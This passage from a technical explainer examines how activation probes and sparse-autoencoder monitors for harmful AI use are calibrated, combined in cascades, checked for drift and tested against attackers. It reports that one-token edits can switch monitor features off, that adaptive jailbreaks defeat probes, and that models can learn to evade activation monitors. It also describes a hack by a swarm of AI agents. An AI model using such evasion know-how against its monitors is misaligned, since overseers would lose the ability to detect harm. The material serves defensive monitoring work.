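The calibration cases must also match the unit that triggers a response. Gao calculates that if a monitor scores ten steps of each agent task, with a 5% false alarm rate per step and independent errors, it will raise an alert on 40% of harmless tasks. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a probe for robot failures that had an AUROC of 0.972. With its threshold set so that 5% of steps in undisturbed runs scored above it, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

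A miss-rate guarantee does not limit false alarms. The bell-curve monitor from earlier could reach a 1% miss rate, but only by flagging about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each threshold against both a false alarm limit and a miss limit, and selects none if none meets both. This procedure is more useful for a monitor with fixed review capacity, because sometimes no threshold is acceptable.

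### Is ranking enough?

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes for high-stakes conversations consistently underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on posts about mental health and on a small set of medical dialogues. The language models they used for comparison were mostly poorly calibrated too. Their test sets were half high-stakes, so the finding applies to balanced data. If only one in 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the same scores would be far too high.

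In a post about the work, McKenzie and colleagues reply that poor calibration isn't necessarily a problem for filtering, though decisions that affect users would need a correction. They are right about filtering, because a filter that passes on the top 1% of traffic uses only the order of the scores, so recalibration wouldn't change what it selects. But the order has to be accurate at the top, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction.

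A developer who sets the blocking threshold by counting errors on realistic traffic can block well even with badly calibrated scores. Calibration becomes essential if the developer instead sets the threshold by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor should block any exchange whose probability of harm exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That rule could block most of the traffic if the scores come from balanced data and haven't been corrected for how rare harm is in practice. A more serious obstacle to blocking is that the best probe catches 43% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false alarm rate, which recalibration will not improve.

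Reviewers can work through a queue from a single probe in order of score, but a queue that merges several probes needs probabilities. Suppose a phishing probe gives 0.6 and a bioweapons probe gives 0.8, both calibrated on balanced data. If phishing occurs in one exchange in 10,000 and bioweapons requests in one in a million, the phishing alert is almost 40 times as likely to be real. A manager may still want someone to read the bioweapons alert first because the harm is so much worse. The raw scores would also put it first, but they don't account for harm. Managers also need probabilities to estimate how many alerts will be real when they plan how many reviewers to hire.

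Ranking is enough for an investigator looking for leads, since each lead gets checked. But a claim that harm is absent depends on the exchanges that raised no alert. If their scores are calibrated, they add up to the expected number of missed cases. For the service's first monitor, which missed 10 cases a day, each day's scores should add up to 10. If the scores were ten times too low, they would add up to 1, and a reliability diagram would not show the difference between 0.00001 and 0.000001. Checking the exchanges by hand would be far too slow. A developer claiming that harm is absent should therefore rely on recall measured on known harmful cases rather than on these small probabilities.

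### Cascades

In a cascade, a language model decides only the exchanges whose probe scores fall between the lower and upper thresholds, so the developer has to set those thresholds around the scores where the probe is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the median score to the language model, which makes sense when half the cases are positive, but they say they would not recommend this in deployment. On the invented service, the exchanges around the median are almost certainly harmless, and the uncertain ones are in the top 1% or so of scores.

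Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferring about 8% of queries to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. They also report that the cascade had a lower error than Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Deferring 8% of queries would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash throughout if those queries cost the average amount, so either they were cheaper than average or the two figures come from different settings. Deferring more queries than was optimal raised the error again, so the probe's confident verdict was better than Flash's on some queries.

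The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also found the best settings by trying thresholds on the test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The share of deferred queries would also change on traffic with fewer attacks and fewer requests that resemble attacks.

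Anthropic's version is stricter, because the probe can't raise a final alert alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. In an earlier version, a small language model did the screening, passing on about 10% of traffic and accounting for about 77% of the cost. The version with probes cost one-eighth as much as the earlier one, and one-fortieth as much as running one large classifier on everything. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where the system runs alongside the live service without acting on its verdicts. On the invented service that would be 500 alerts a day, well within the review budget, although a flag rate doesn't measure how much harm the system misses.

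The main risk is that harmful exchanges the probe scores low never reach the language model. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss for attacks on websites. With no screening, the main monitor escalated 99% of one type of attack absent from its training data. When a classifier screened traffic first and forwarded only the top-scoring 20%, the cascade escalated 79% of these attacks with one classifier and 19% with another. Sending the exchanges that the first monitor clears to a more expensive second monitor recovers some misses but gives up most of the saving. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), one such arrangement raised recall from 88% to 92% but sent 58% of requests to the second monitor, so it was only 1.7 times cheaper than sending them all. Where harm is rare, the first monitor clears nearly all traffic,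 so this arrangement would save almost nothing.

A second monitor removes fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that the two monitors' likelihood ratios multiply if their errors are independent. In the earlier cascade, the probe had 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and the language model confirmed 95% of the real alerts. If the language model also confirms 9% of the false ones, precision rises from 0.9% to 8.7%. If it makes the same mistake on half of the probe's false alarms and confirms 9% of the rest, precision is only 1.5%. *Agentic Security* calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". A probe and a language model that reads the text are more likely to make different mistakes, and McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a language model weaker than the probe could improve the results. The benefit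 will vary between pairs, so a developer should test the whole cascade on the same labelled exchanges instead of multiplying the results of separate tests.

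## Detecting when deployment data differ from test data

The error rates in the previous sections apply only to data like the monitor's test data. When the service's traffic drifts away from those data, the monitor's scores still look much as they did before. A developer can try to build a monitor that keeps working on unfamiliar data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports some success from adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations, which helped most when labelled examples were few or the test data differed from the training data. But nobody can test a monitor in advance on everything it will meet, so the developer also needs a way to notice that the data have changed. Google DeepMind had thought to test its early probes on long prompts, and only for that reason found that they missed long attacks.

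A detector can recognise a shift in the data without recognising errors, as the robot experiments by Mahato and Ren illustrate. They fitted a failure probe to runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. When they moved the image sideways instead, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. When they changed the colours, the robot did not fail in any of 100 runs, although it had failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs. A detector of unusual images would have flagged the runs with changed colours and missed the failures in the undisturbed ones. An alarm about a shift is therefore a reason to retest a monitor, but it doesn't show that the monitor is wrong.

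### Four kinds of change

Statisticians classify shifts between test and deployment data by which probability distribution changes, such as the distribution of the text of exchanges or of their correct labels, harmful or harmless. A monitor that reads a model's activations can also be affected by changes to that model.

| Change in | What differs from the test data | Example on the invented service |
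|---|---|---|
| Inputs | *p*(*x*), the mix of texts, while each text keeps its label | Customers start running agents for hours at a time |
| Base rate | *p*(*y*), the share of exchanges that are harmful, while harmful exchanges look the same as before | Fraudsters recommend the service to one another, and 100 harmful exchanges a day become 500 |
| What counts as harmful | *p*(*y* given *x*), the label that a particular text deserves | The company bans the collection of personal data from websites, which it used to allow |
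| The monitored model | The activations the model computes for a particular text | Engineers fine-tune the model and leave the probe as it was |

A change in the base rate does the least damage. The monitor's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. If harmful exchanges rise to 500 a day, the precision of the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 4.3%. However, its calibrated probabilities become far too low, and the review team may need more people. A change in what counts as harmful can make a monitor wrong immediately, even if the traffic and the model haven't changed.

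A change in the model can make a probe miss harmful requests. The toy probe from the first section, with **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 0.82. Suppose that fine-tuning rotates the model's activations by 45 degrees, so that the same text now produces (0.71, 1.41). The new total is 1.41 − 1.41 − 1 = −1 and the score is 0.27, so a harmful request that used to raise an alert at a threshold of 0.5 now passes. An entirely new model might have activations with a different number of dimensions, in which case the old probe would fail with an error message. After fine-tuning, the probe still runs, so the failure is easier to miss. Before release, the developer can measure how far a particular update moves the activations.

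### Distance from the training activations

Most shift detectors need no labels and can run on all traffic. A common one measures how far a new activation **x** lies from those of the training texts, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

*D*(**x**) = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)).

**μ** is the mean of the training activations and **Σ** is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Because the distance uses the inverse of **Σ**, a deviation counts for more where the training activations varied little. If two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, an activation that is 3 above the mean in both has a distance of √(1² + 6²) = 6.1, nearly all of it from the second number. The developer sets the alarm level using held-out texts, for example at the distance that 1% of them exceed.

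With 4,000 numbers per activation, **Σ** has about 8 million distinct entries. The developer needs more than 4,000 texts before the matrix can have an inverse, and usually adds a small constant to its diagonal to keep the result stable. With activations this long, changes that matter can also be too small to notice in *D*². If the training activations follow a bell curve in every direction, *D*² averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 89. Moving an exchange five standard deviations along the one direction the probe reads adds about 25 to *D*², which is well within the ordinary variation, but could easily carry the exchange across the threshold. Measuring the distance along the probe's direction separately would reveal the move.

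No version of the distance changes when a new policy redefines harm, because the activations stay the same. The distance also changes very little when harmful exchanges become more common, because the additional ones resemble those the developer has already seen.

### Reconstruction error and dictionaries under shift

Another check is the SAE's reconstruction error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², which tends to rise on activations unlike those the SAE learned from. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the SAE's dictionary reflects the directions prominent in its training data. When the data change, for instance to another language, the model uses somewhat different directions and the dictionary no longer lines up with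 them.

The researchers call the distance between the two sets of directions the *faithfulness gap*. They prove that the extra loss from projecting the new activations onto the old directions lies between two fixed multiples of the gap's square. When each activation has two numbers, these multiples are equal. Suppose such activations have an average squared length of 10, with 9 along their main direction and 1 perpendicular to it. A dictionary with a single direction loses 1 (10%) if it matches the main direction, and 3 (30%) if it is 30 degrees away from that direction.

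A developer can look for such a shift without labels by comparing the average of **xxᵀ** on old and new data. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a dictionary that matched the old data, the gap is at most a constant times the change in this average. The change can overstate the problem, because doubling every activation would quadruple the average without altering any direction. It can also be too small to notice when the problem is serious. Harmful exchanges make up 0.01% of the invented service's traffic, so a completely new style of attack would barely affect the overall average.

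Lim and colleagues also propose repairing the dictionary by rotating it onto the new directions and then refitting it, using only unlabelled activations. They judged the result by causal faithfulness, which tests whether the features cited in an explanation affect the model's output. The repaired dictionaries matched or beat ones retrained on the new data. For explaining a model's behaviour, this fix is promising and takes few resources.

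This repair would not fix a monitor that uses a feature's value as its score. It leaves the encoder unchanged, so each text activates the same features as strongly as before, and the monitor would raise the same alerts and miss the same harm. The reconstruction error would fall, however, and a developer who had been using it as a warning sign might conclude that the problem was solved. Only a test on labelled cases from the new data can show whether the monitor works on that data.

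Reconstruction error also fails to detect harmful requests that combine familiar features in a new way. A dictionary with one feature for school timetables and another for crowd sizes can accurately reconstruct the activations of a request that uses both to plan an attack.

### Comparing recent scores with earlier ones

A developer can compare a whole day's scores with those from a reference period instead of examining exchanges one at a time. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) mentions three statistics for measuring drift between the two.

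The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is found by comparing the share of exchanges below each possible score in the two periods and taking the largest difference. With a million exchanges in each period, a difference of 0.19 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. Ordinary differences between a Monday and a Sunday could exceed that, so the test would probably raise an alarm on most days. But a rise from 100 to 500 harmful exchanges changes only 0.04% of the traffic, so it can't produce a difference larger than 0.04 percentage points.

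The *population stability index* sorts scores into bins and adds up

Σ_b (*q*_b − *r*_b) ln(*q*_b / *r*_b),

where *r*_b is bin *b*'s share of the reference scores and *q*_b its share of the recent ones. Credit analysts, who use the index widely, conventionally treat values below 0.1 as stable. If alerts doubled from 1% to 2% of traffic, an index with one bin for alerts and one for everything else would be 0.007. The convention suits lenders, whose applicants change gradually and in large numbers, but it is far too relaxed for a rare harm.

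*Maximum mean discrepancy* can compare activations as well as scores. It measures whether activations from the same period resemble one another more, on average, than activations from different periods do. It can therefore detect a change in activations that does not affect the scores, but it too is an average over all traffic.

For a rare harm, counting alerts is simpler and often better. With 500 harmful exchanges a day, the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 10,445 alerts instead of 10,089. If daily counts varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be about 100, so the increase would stand out. Alert counts are much less useful for detecting a drop in recall. If attackers found a wording that halved the monitor's recall, alerts would fall by only 45 a day. Reviewers who read every alert would see a clear drop in confirmed cases, from 90 to 45, but they would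 see the same drop if half the attackers had moved to another service.

Shakhovska and colleagues provide some evidence that checks can work without labels. On a dataset of climate discourse, a drift measure computed from the inputs alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a model's errors up to six years ahead. Withholding answers when the measure was high cut errors by 28%. This supports using such checks to detect gradual changes that affect much of the traffic, but a new attack that appears in only a few dozen exchanges out of a million is much harder to detect.

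### Certifying what a tool relies on

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that excellent results on a large test set cannot guarantee that a monitor will still work when deployment data differ from the test data. They construct two models with identical inputs, labels and outputs on the test data, so accuracy, calibration and every other measure computed from those data are the same for both. Only one of the models still works on different data.

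The construction is easy to reproduce with the toy probe. Each activation gets a third number, which is zero for every test text, and a second probe computes the same total as the first but subtracts five times that number. The two probes give every test text the same score, so they have the same recall, AUROC and reliability diagram. If a new language or a model update then sets the third number to 1, the second probe's total for the harmful request that scored 0.82 falls from 1.5 to −3.5, and its score falls to 0.03.

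Shakhovska and colleagues use their pair of models to show that this can happen, and don't claim that it is typical. Either deliberate tampering or ordinary training could cause it. Gradient descent changes a linear probe's weights only along directions that occur in the training activations, so a weight on an unused direction keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights removes it. The variation along the hidden direction also doesn't need to be exactly zero. When the researchers let that direction vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the two models' coverage (the share of cases for which a conformal prediction includes the right answer) differed by less than 0.005, while the difference between their explanations stayed near 0.4.

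They propose a separate certificate for what the model's decisions depend on. For a linear probe, this could mean comparing its weights with those of a trusted reference version and checking for large weights on directions that hardly varied in the test data. Neither certificate replaces the other. In their experiments, the check on predictions failed under drift, while the check on explanations failed when data were scarce or the model had been compressed.

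The theorem does not rule out the methods described above, because it concerns what a developer can learn before the shift. A Mahalanobis check on live traffic would flag the toy example immediately, since the third number had never varied before. The result is more troubling for a company that rents a monitor through an interface returning only scores. The company can't inspect the weights or activations, so it would have to rely on an audit by the vendor or a third party with access.

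| Check | Inputs | Base rate | What counts as harmful | Monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training activations | Misses new harm that resembles familiar text | Misses nearly all changes | Misses all changes | Misses small moves along important directions |
| Reconstruction error | Misses new combinations of known features | Misses nearly all changes | Misses all changes | Misses moves the dictionary can still rebuild |
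| Score distributions and alert counts | Misses changes in a small share of traffic | Misses small changes | Misses all changes | Misses moves that leave the overall distribution alone |
| Random review of unflagged traffic | Misses rare failures for days or weeks | Misses small changes for weeks | Misses changes the reviewers haven't been told about | Misses small losses of recall for weeks |

### What random review can find

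Random review means labelling a random sample of the exchanges that raised no alert. It needs no assumption about what a shift would look like, and it counts the monitor's misses directly. Its weakness is that misses are rare, at 10 a day among the invented service's 989,911 unflagged exchanges. A 5% sample contains 49,496 exchanges and, on average, half a harmful one. The chance that it contains at least one is

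1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

so on most days the sample contains nothing to find, even for a perfect reviewer. It takes six days to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Finding no harmful exchanges in a day's sample is weak evidence that the monitor missed few. If it had missed 59, the sample would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore rules out 59 or more misses with 95% confidence, but not 58. If the monitor also had 90 confirmed alerts that day, its recall could be as low as 61% (90 of 148).

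Sampling detects large changes sooner than small ones. If the monitor stops catching anything, 100 harmful exchanges a day go unflagged and the daily sample contains five of them on average. An alarm set at three or more would have an 88% chance of going off that day, compared with about 1% on a normal day. If the daily misses only double, from 10 to 20, the developer has to combine about 20 days of samples to have a better than 80% chance of detecting the increase, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. By then the monitor will have missed 400 harmful exchanges, 200 more than usual.

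People can't read a sample of this size, because at five minutes per exchange it would take more than 4,000 hours a day, or about 500 people. A language model has to read it first, and its errors limit what the review can find. With 95% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the model would pass on about 50 harmless exchanges a day and one harmful exchange roughly every two days. One person could check those in about four hours a day.

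Long records of agent work are much more expensive to review. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the independent evaluator METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents, known as the Hugging Face incident. METR used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, along with 1.2 million file fragments. It spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although a full investigation costs more than a quick screening. They also report that METR still had doubts at the end about whether its AI reviewers had described the agents' behaviour truthfully. A developer can measure this kind of error by mixing known harmful cases into the sample and counting how many the reviewer recognises.

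Sampling high-scoring unflagged exchanges more heavily can find more misses with the same effort. Suppose eight of the ten daily misses score in the top 5% of unflagged traffic. If half the sample comes from that band and half from the rest, it will contain about four harmful exchanges a day instead of 0.5. To estimate total misses, the developer then weights each harmful exchange by the inverse of its sampling rate, counting it twice if it comes from the top band and 38 times otherwise. The gain depends on knowing which scores the misses receive, and this may change when the data shift. Sampling low-scoring exchanges is inefficient on normal days, but they are the only part of the sample that can reveal a type of harm the monitor now scores low.

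Users' reactions can also point reviewers to failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how people respond to a model. This concentrates the search on conversations where something seems to have gone wrong, but it works only for failures that annoy or surprise the user, so it would miss a case where someone asked for malware and received it.

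### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its own agents that combines several of these checks. The system passes on the activity that its activation probes flag and a random 5% of the rest, so cases the probes miss can still reach the layers above. If the probes miss every instance of a harmful pattern, the sample has a 5% chance of including it when it appears in one conversation, and a 64% chance of including at least one instance when it appears in 20.

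OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and separately audits current internal traffic. Replaying recorded incidents is a good way to check that an update has not broken the monitor. However, the resulting detection rates measure the whole system, including the model-based reviewer and the later investigations, so they are not evidence about the probes alone. In the example with 20 conversations, a system whose probes caught nothing could still detect nearly two-thirds of such incidents if the reviewer recognised every case it reviewed.

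Replay also tends to overstate recall, because the record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The recorded text came from earlier models, and a new model may misbehave in a different style, so a high detection rate on old transcripts is weak evidence that the tool will catch the new model's misbehavior. Audits of current traffic partly address this problem, but they have the same sample-size limits as any other random review.

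### When to test again

Developers can detect some changes only in the data, but many others result from their own decisions, which they can prepare for. A retesting plan should list in advance the events that trigger retesting and what each one requires.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new version, fine-tuning or compression of the monitored model | Recompute the activations for the stored test texts, retrain the probe if its scores have moved, set the threshold again and measure the errors in every context |
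| A new language, tool, context length or group of customers | Add it to the coverage table and test it before launch |
| A new policy on what counts as harmful | Relabel the test set, starting with cases near the changed boundary, and brief the reviewers |
| A change to another monitor in the cascade | Test the whole cascade |
| An alarm from a shift detector | Label a sample of the unusual exchanges and measure the monitor's errors on them |
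| A confirmed harmful case that raised no alert | Collect similar cases and test them as a separate subtype |
| A fixed interval, such as three months | Repeat the main tests on recent traffic, since slow drift may trigger no alarm |

Developers can retest a probe after a model update only if they have kept the original texts. Saved activations come from the old model, so a probe that still works on them may fail on the new model. Conformal thresholds also need new calibration scores, because the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable.

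Running the same texts through both versions of the model makes small losses much easier to detect. Suppose the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 harmful test cases before an update and 880 after it. If these results came from two separate test sets, the difference could easily be chance. If they came from the same texts, the developer can look at the cases whose verdict changed. If the monitor now misses 25 cases it used to catch and catches 5 it used to miss, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about three times in 10,000. The developer then knows that the update has damaged the monitor, and can retrain the probe before releasing the new model.

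## Measuring adversarial robustness

The shifts described so far can happen even if nobody knows the monitor exists. An attacker causes one on purpose by searching for requests on which the monitor fails. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how hard that search will be. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and a user can tell when it has blocked one. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a user who tries 22 wordings has about a 90% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The monitor's recall on a random sample of harmful requests is still 90%, but that figure does not apply to requests this user has selected for getting past it.

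*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of AI systems' responses, treats ordinary safety and resistance to attack as related but separate properties. An earlier version introduced a measure that subtracts a system's score under attack from its score on ordinary prompts. A small difference isn't necessarily good, because a system that scores poorly on ordinary prompts has fewer points to lose. Similarly, if one monitor's recall falls from 95% to 60% under attack and another's falls from 50% to 40%, the second loses less but the first still catches more. A developer therefore needs to know each monitor's recall both with and without an attack.

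### Four levels of pressure

Robustness tests are designed for different levels of adversarial pressure. In the table, a *jailbreak* is a way of presenting a request that gets past a model's safety training.

| Level | Source of the pressure | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody is trying to avoid detection | Ordinary labelled exchanges |
| Unaware user | Someone tries to get past the model's refusals without knowing about the monitor | Jailbreaks collected before the monitor existed |
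| Adapting user | Someone learns which attempts the monitor catches and changes the next one | Testers who can see or infer the monitor's verdicts |
| Model trained against the monitor | Training has rewarded the model for low monitor scores | Tests on the trained model, with labels that don't depend on the monitor |

A sophisticated attack is not necessarily adaptive. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attacker adaptive only if the attacker consults the monitor, or a stand-in for it, when choosing what to send. By this definition, an attack optimized by computer for days against a model's refusals is not adaptive towards a probe unless verdicts from the probe or a stand-in influenced it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies the same standard to its own results. It reports that models fine-tuned with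 guidance from probes stayed mostly harmless under two kinds of jailbreak, but acknowledges that this can't establish security because the attacks didn't take the probes into account.

At the fourth level, *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) shows that models can learn to evade activation monitors. If a monitor's scores played any part in training, even in choosing between two finished versions of a model, the developer should record this and test the monitor again on the resulting model.

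The intended use determines which level to test. A tool that gives investigators leads may need only the first, while a monitor that blocks users' requests needs the third. A claim that a model has no hidden goal needs the fourth if training could have taught the model to hide one.

### What a robustness figure must state

A statement such as "the monitor stops 98% of attacks" is almost meaningless unless readers also know the level of pressure, the attacker's effort, the false alarm rate and whether the harmful behaviour still occurred.

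Effort includes the number of attempts, the hours spent, and the attacker's skill and access to the system. A success rate per attempt is not enough to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. A 25% rate could mean that each attempt has a 25% chance of success on any request, in which case ten attempts at a request give a 94% chance of at least one success. It could also mean that attempts always succeed on a quarter of requests and never on the rest, in which case repeating an attempt does not help. Testers can distinguish these cases by repeating attempts on each request, as Kramár and colleagues did at Google DeepMind with 20 independent runs on each of 100 requests.

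Measuring robustness requires the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate, because a monitor that flags everything never misses an attack. One of DeepMind's probes missed only 0.8% of attacks that used known jailbreaks and 3.94% in a harder, adaptive test, the lowest figures of any method in the study. But it also raised false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts, a rate too high for deployment.

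An attacker who gets past a monitor may receive a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions disguised in two ways, both of a kind that had defeated an earlier monitor. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Counting every evasion as a successful attack therefore overstates the harm. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers warn.

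### How far one token can change an SAE's features

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a very small change to a text can alter the SAE features it activates. The paper compares the SAE with an imagined true mapping from texts to concepts. The SAE may depart from this mapping by activating very different features for texts with similar meanings, or similar features for texts with unrelated meanings. In a monitor, the first failure could make a harmful request lose the features that would raise an alert, and the second could make its features resemble those of an innocent request.

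Their main measure is the *concept overlap ratio*. If **z**₁ and **z**₂ are the feature values for two texts, and *I*ₖ(**z**) is the set of the *k* most active features, then

overlap = |*I*ₖ(**z**₁) ∩ *I*ₖ(**z**₂)| / *k*.

If *k* is 50 and the two sets have 14 features in common, the overlap is 28%. Li and colleagues set *k* to the number of features active on the second text of each pair.

Each attack replaced or added only one token. For a text of *n* tokens, there were *n* + 1 separate searches, one for replacing each token and one for adding a token at the end, and the reported result is their average. A real attacker would use whichever position worked best, so the averages understate what a single token can do.

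The study covered two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with published SAEs for each. The texts came from four datasets: harmful and harmless instructions, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about the arts and about science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the researchers chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts with a low initial overlap, below 30% in most cases.

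On Gemma 2 9B with harmful instructions, a one-token change reduced a text's overlap with its original version to 20–30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. In one published example, the overlap between a request about insider trading and a question about analogue watches rose from 28.7% to 57.9%. The searches also switched more than 60% of individually chosen features on or off, succeeding about 90% of the time when switching them off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features least active on the original text, many of which may never activate on any text. Results on the other models and datasets showed similar trends.

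The success rate for switching features off is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a single feature as a monitor. The overlap ratio is less directly relevant, because a text could lose 80% of its top features and keep the one that triggers the alert. Harmless rewording also lowers the ratio. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, overlap with the original dropped to between 66 and 73%, but none of the chosen features switched on or off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found similar instability when they added compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20 to 60% of the features active on the noun disappeared.

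Li and colleagues specified an adaptive attacker with full access to the model and the SAE, and set clear limits on the attacker's effort. But they did not set an alert threshold, so there is no false alarm rate, and they did not test whether the models would still have carried out the harmful instructions. Their figures therefore measure how unstable the features are, and a developer can't read them as a monitor's miss rate.

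### Does changing one token preserve the meaning?

The one-token limit is meant to keep the meaning of the text nearly constant. Li and colleagues justify it by assuming that, for some positive constants *L*₁ and *L*₂,

*L*₁ · *d*ₓ ≤ *d*_c ≤ *L*₂ · *d*ₓ,

where *d*ₓ is the number of single-token edits that separate two texts and *d*_c is the difference in their meanings. In other words, meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edits.

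Language often doesn't work like this. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning with one edit. A very large *L*₂ would allow for that, but then a one-token limit would no longer guarantee a small change in meaning. A good paraphrase can also change every word and keep the meaning, which contradicts the left-hand inequality if the two meanings are identical.

Some of the study's examples have this problem. One search changed the headline "Federated sales decline in August" into one about declining "defenses", and a good SAE should activate different features for the new headline. Other searches inserted fragments of computer code into ordinary sentences. The drop to between 20 and 30% therefore includes both real failures and correct responses to changed text, in unknown proportions. A stricter test would count only the altered texts that people judge to have kept their original meaning.

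This objection is much weaker against the second kind of failure. Changing one token does not plausibly turn a request about insider trading into a question about watches, so the increase in overlap there is an error in the SAE or the underlying model.

### Is the weakness in the SAE or in the model?

Knowing which part is at fault helps a developer decide whether to replace the SAE or distrust activations altogether. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the same models' activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether an instruction was harmful. They then tested each probe on 600 of the altered texts. The probes' miss rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, so the broad concept was nearly always still in the activations.

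This suggests that much of the weakness lies in the SAE, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe had to detect only one broad concept, while the overlap ratio covers many narrow ones. The searches also targeted the SAE, so they tested the probes only at the second level of pressure. An attacker who targeted the probes directly might have done much better.

More direct evidence comes from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often SAE features stayed active after the input was paraphrased. The SAEs kept only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input. In SAEs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features from 65% to 50%, while dictionary size made little difference. Rare features tend to score just above the cut-off, so a slight change in wording can push them below it.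 The features closest to the cut-off became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

Huang and colleagues then changed how they trained the SAE without changing GPT-2, which raised the figure for rare features from 47% to 56% on a separate set of texts. GPT-2 therefore cannot have been the only cause of the lower figure. But the same change did not help on Gemma 2 9B. The averages also exclude features active on fewer than 0.5% of inputs, and a feature for a serious harm could easily be rarer than that.

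Other results suggest that the problem lies in the model, or at least in the choice of layer. Bolik and colleagues found that up to about 60% of the features that disappeared from the model's middle layers had been active in an earlier layer. A monitor that reads a single layer can therefore miss a concept that was available in another. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that a network becomes vulnerable when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, because a change aimed at one concept then disturbs others. The paper demonstrates this in small synthetic networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't establish that this overlap causes the vulnerability, and that the evidence from deep networks is correlational.

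The SAE seems responsible for a substantial part of the instability, but probably not all of it. An SAE can also make the model harder to attack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction as the model ran. Across six models, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one type of jailbreak and from 19% to 10% for another, even though the attacks adapted to the modified models. But these figures measure the models' answers, not the accuracy of any feature. The attacks also had a fixed budget, so the SAE may have made a successful attack slower to find without making it impossible.

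### Static and adaptive tests of the same monitor

A *static* test uses a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. The Gemini probe study includes both, along with undisguised attacks:

| Monitor | Undisguised attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Missed under adaptive red teaming | False alarms on short ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
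| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% |

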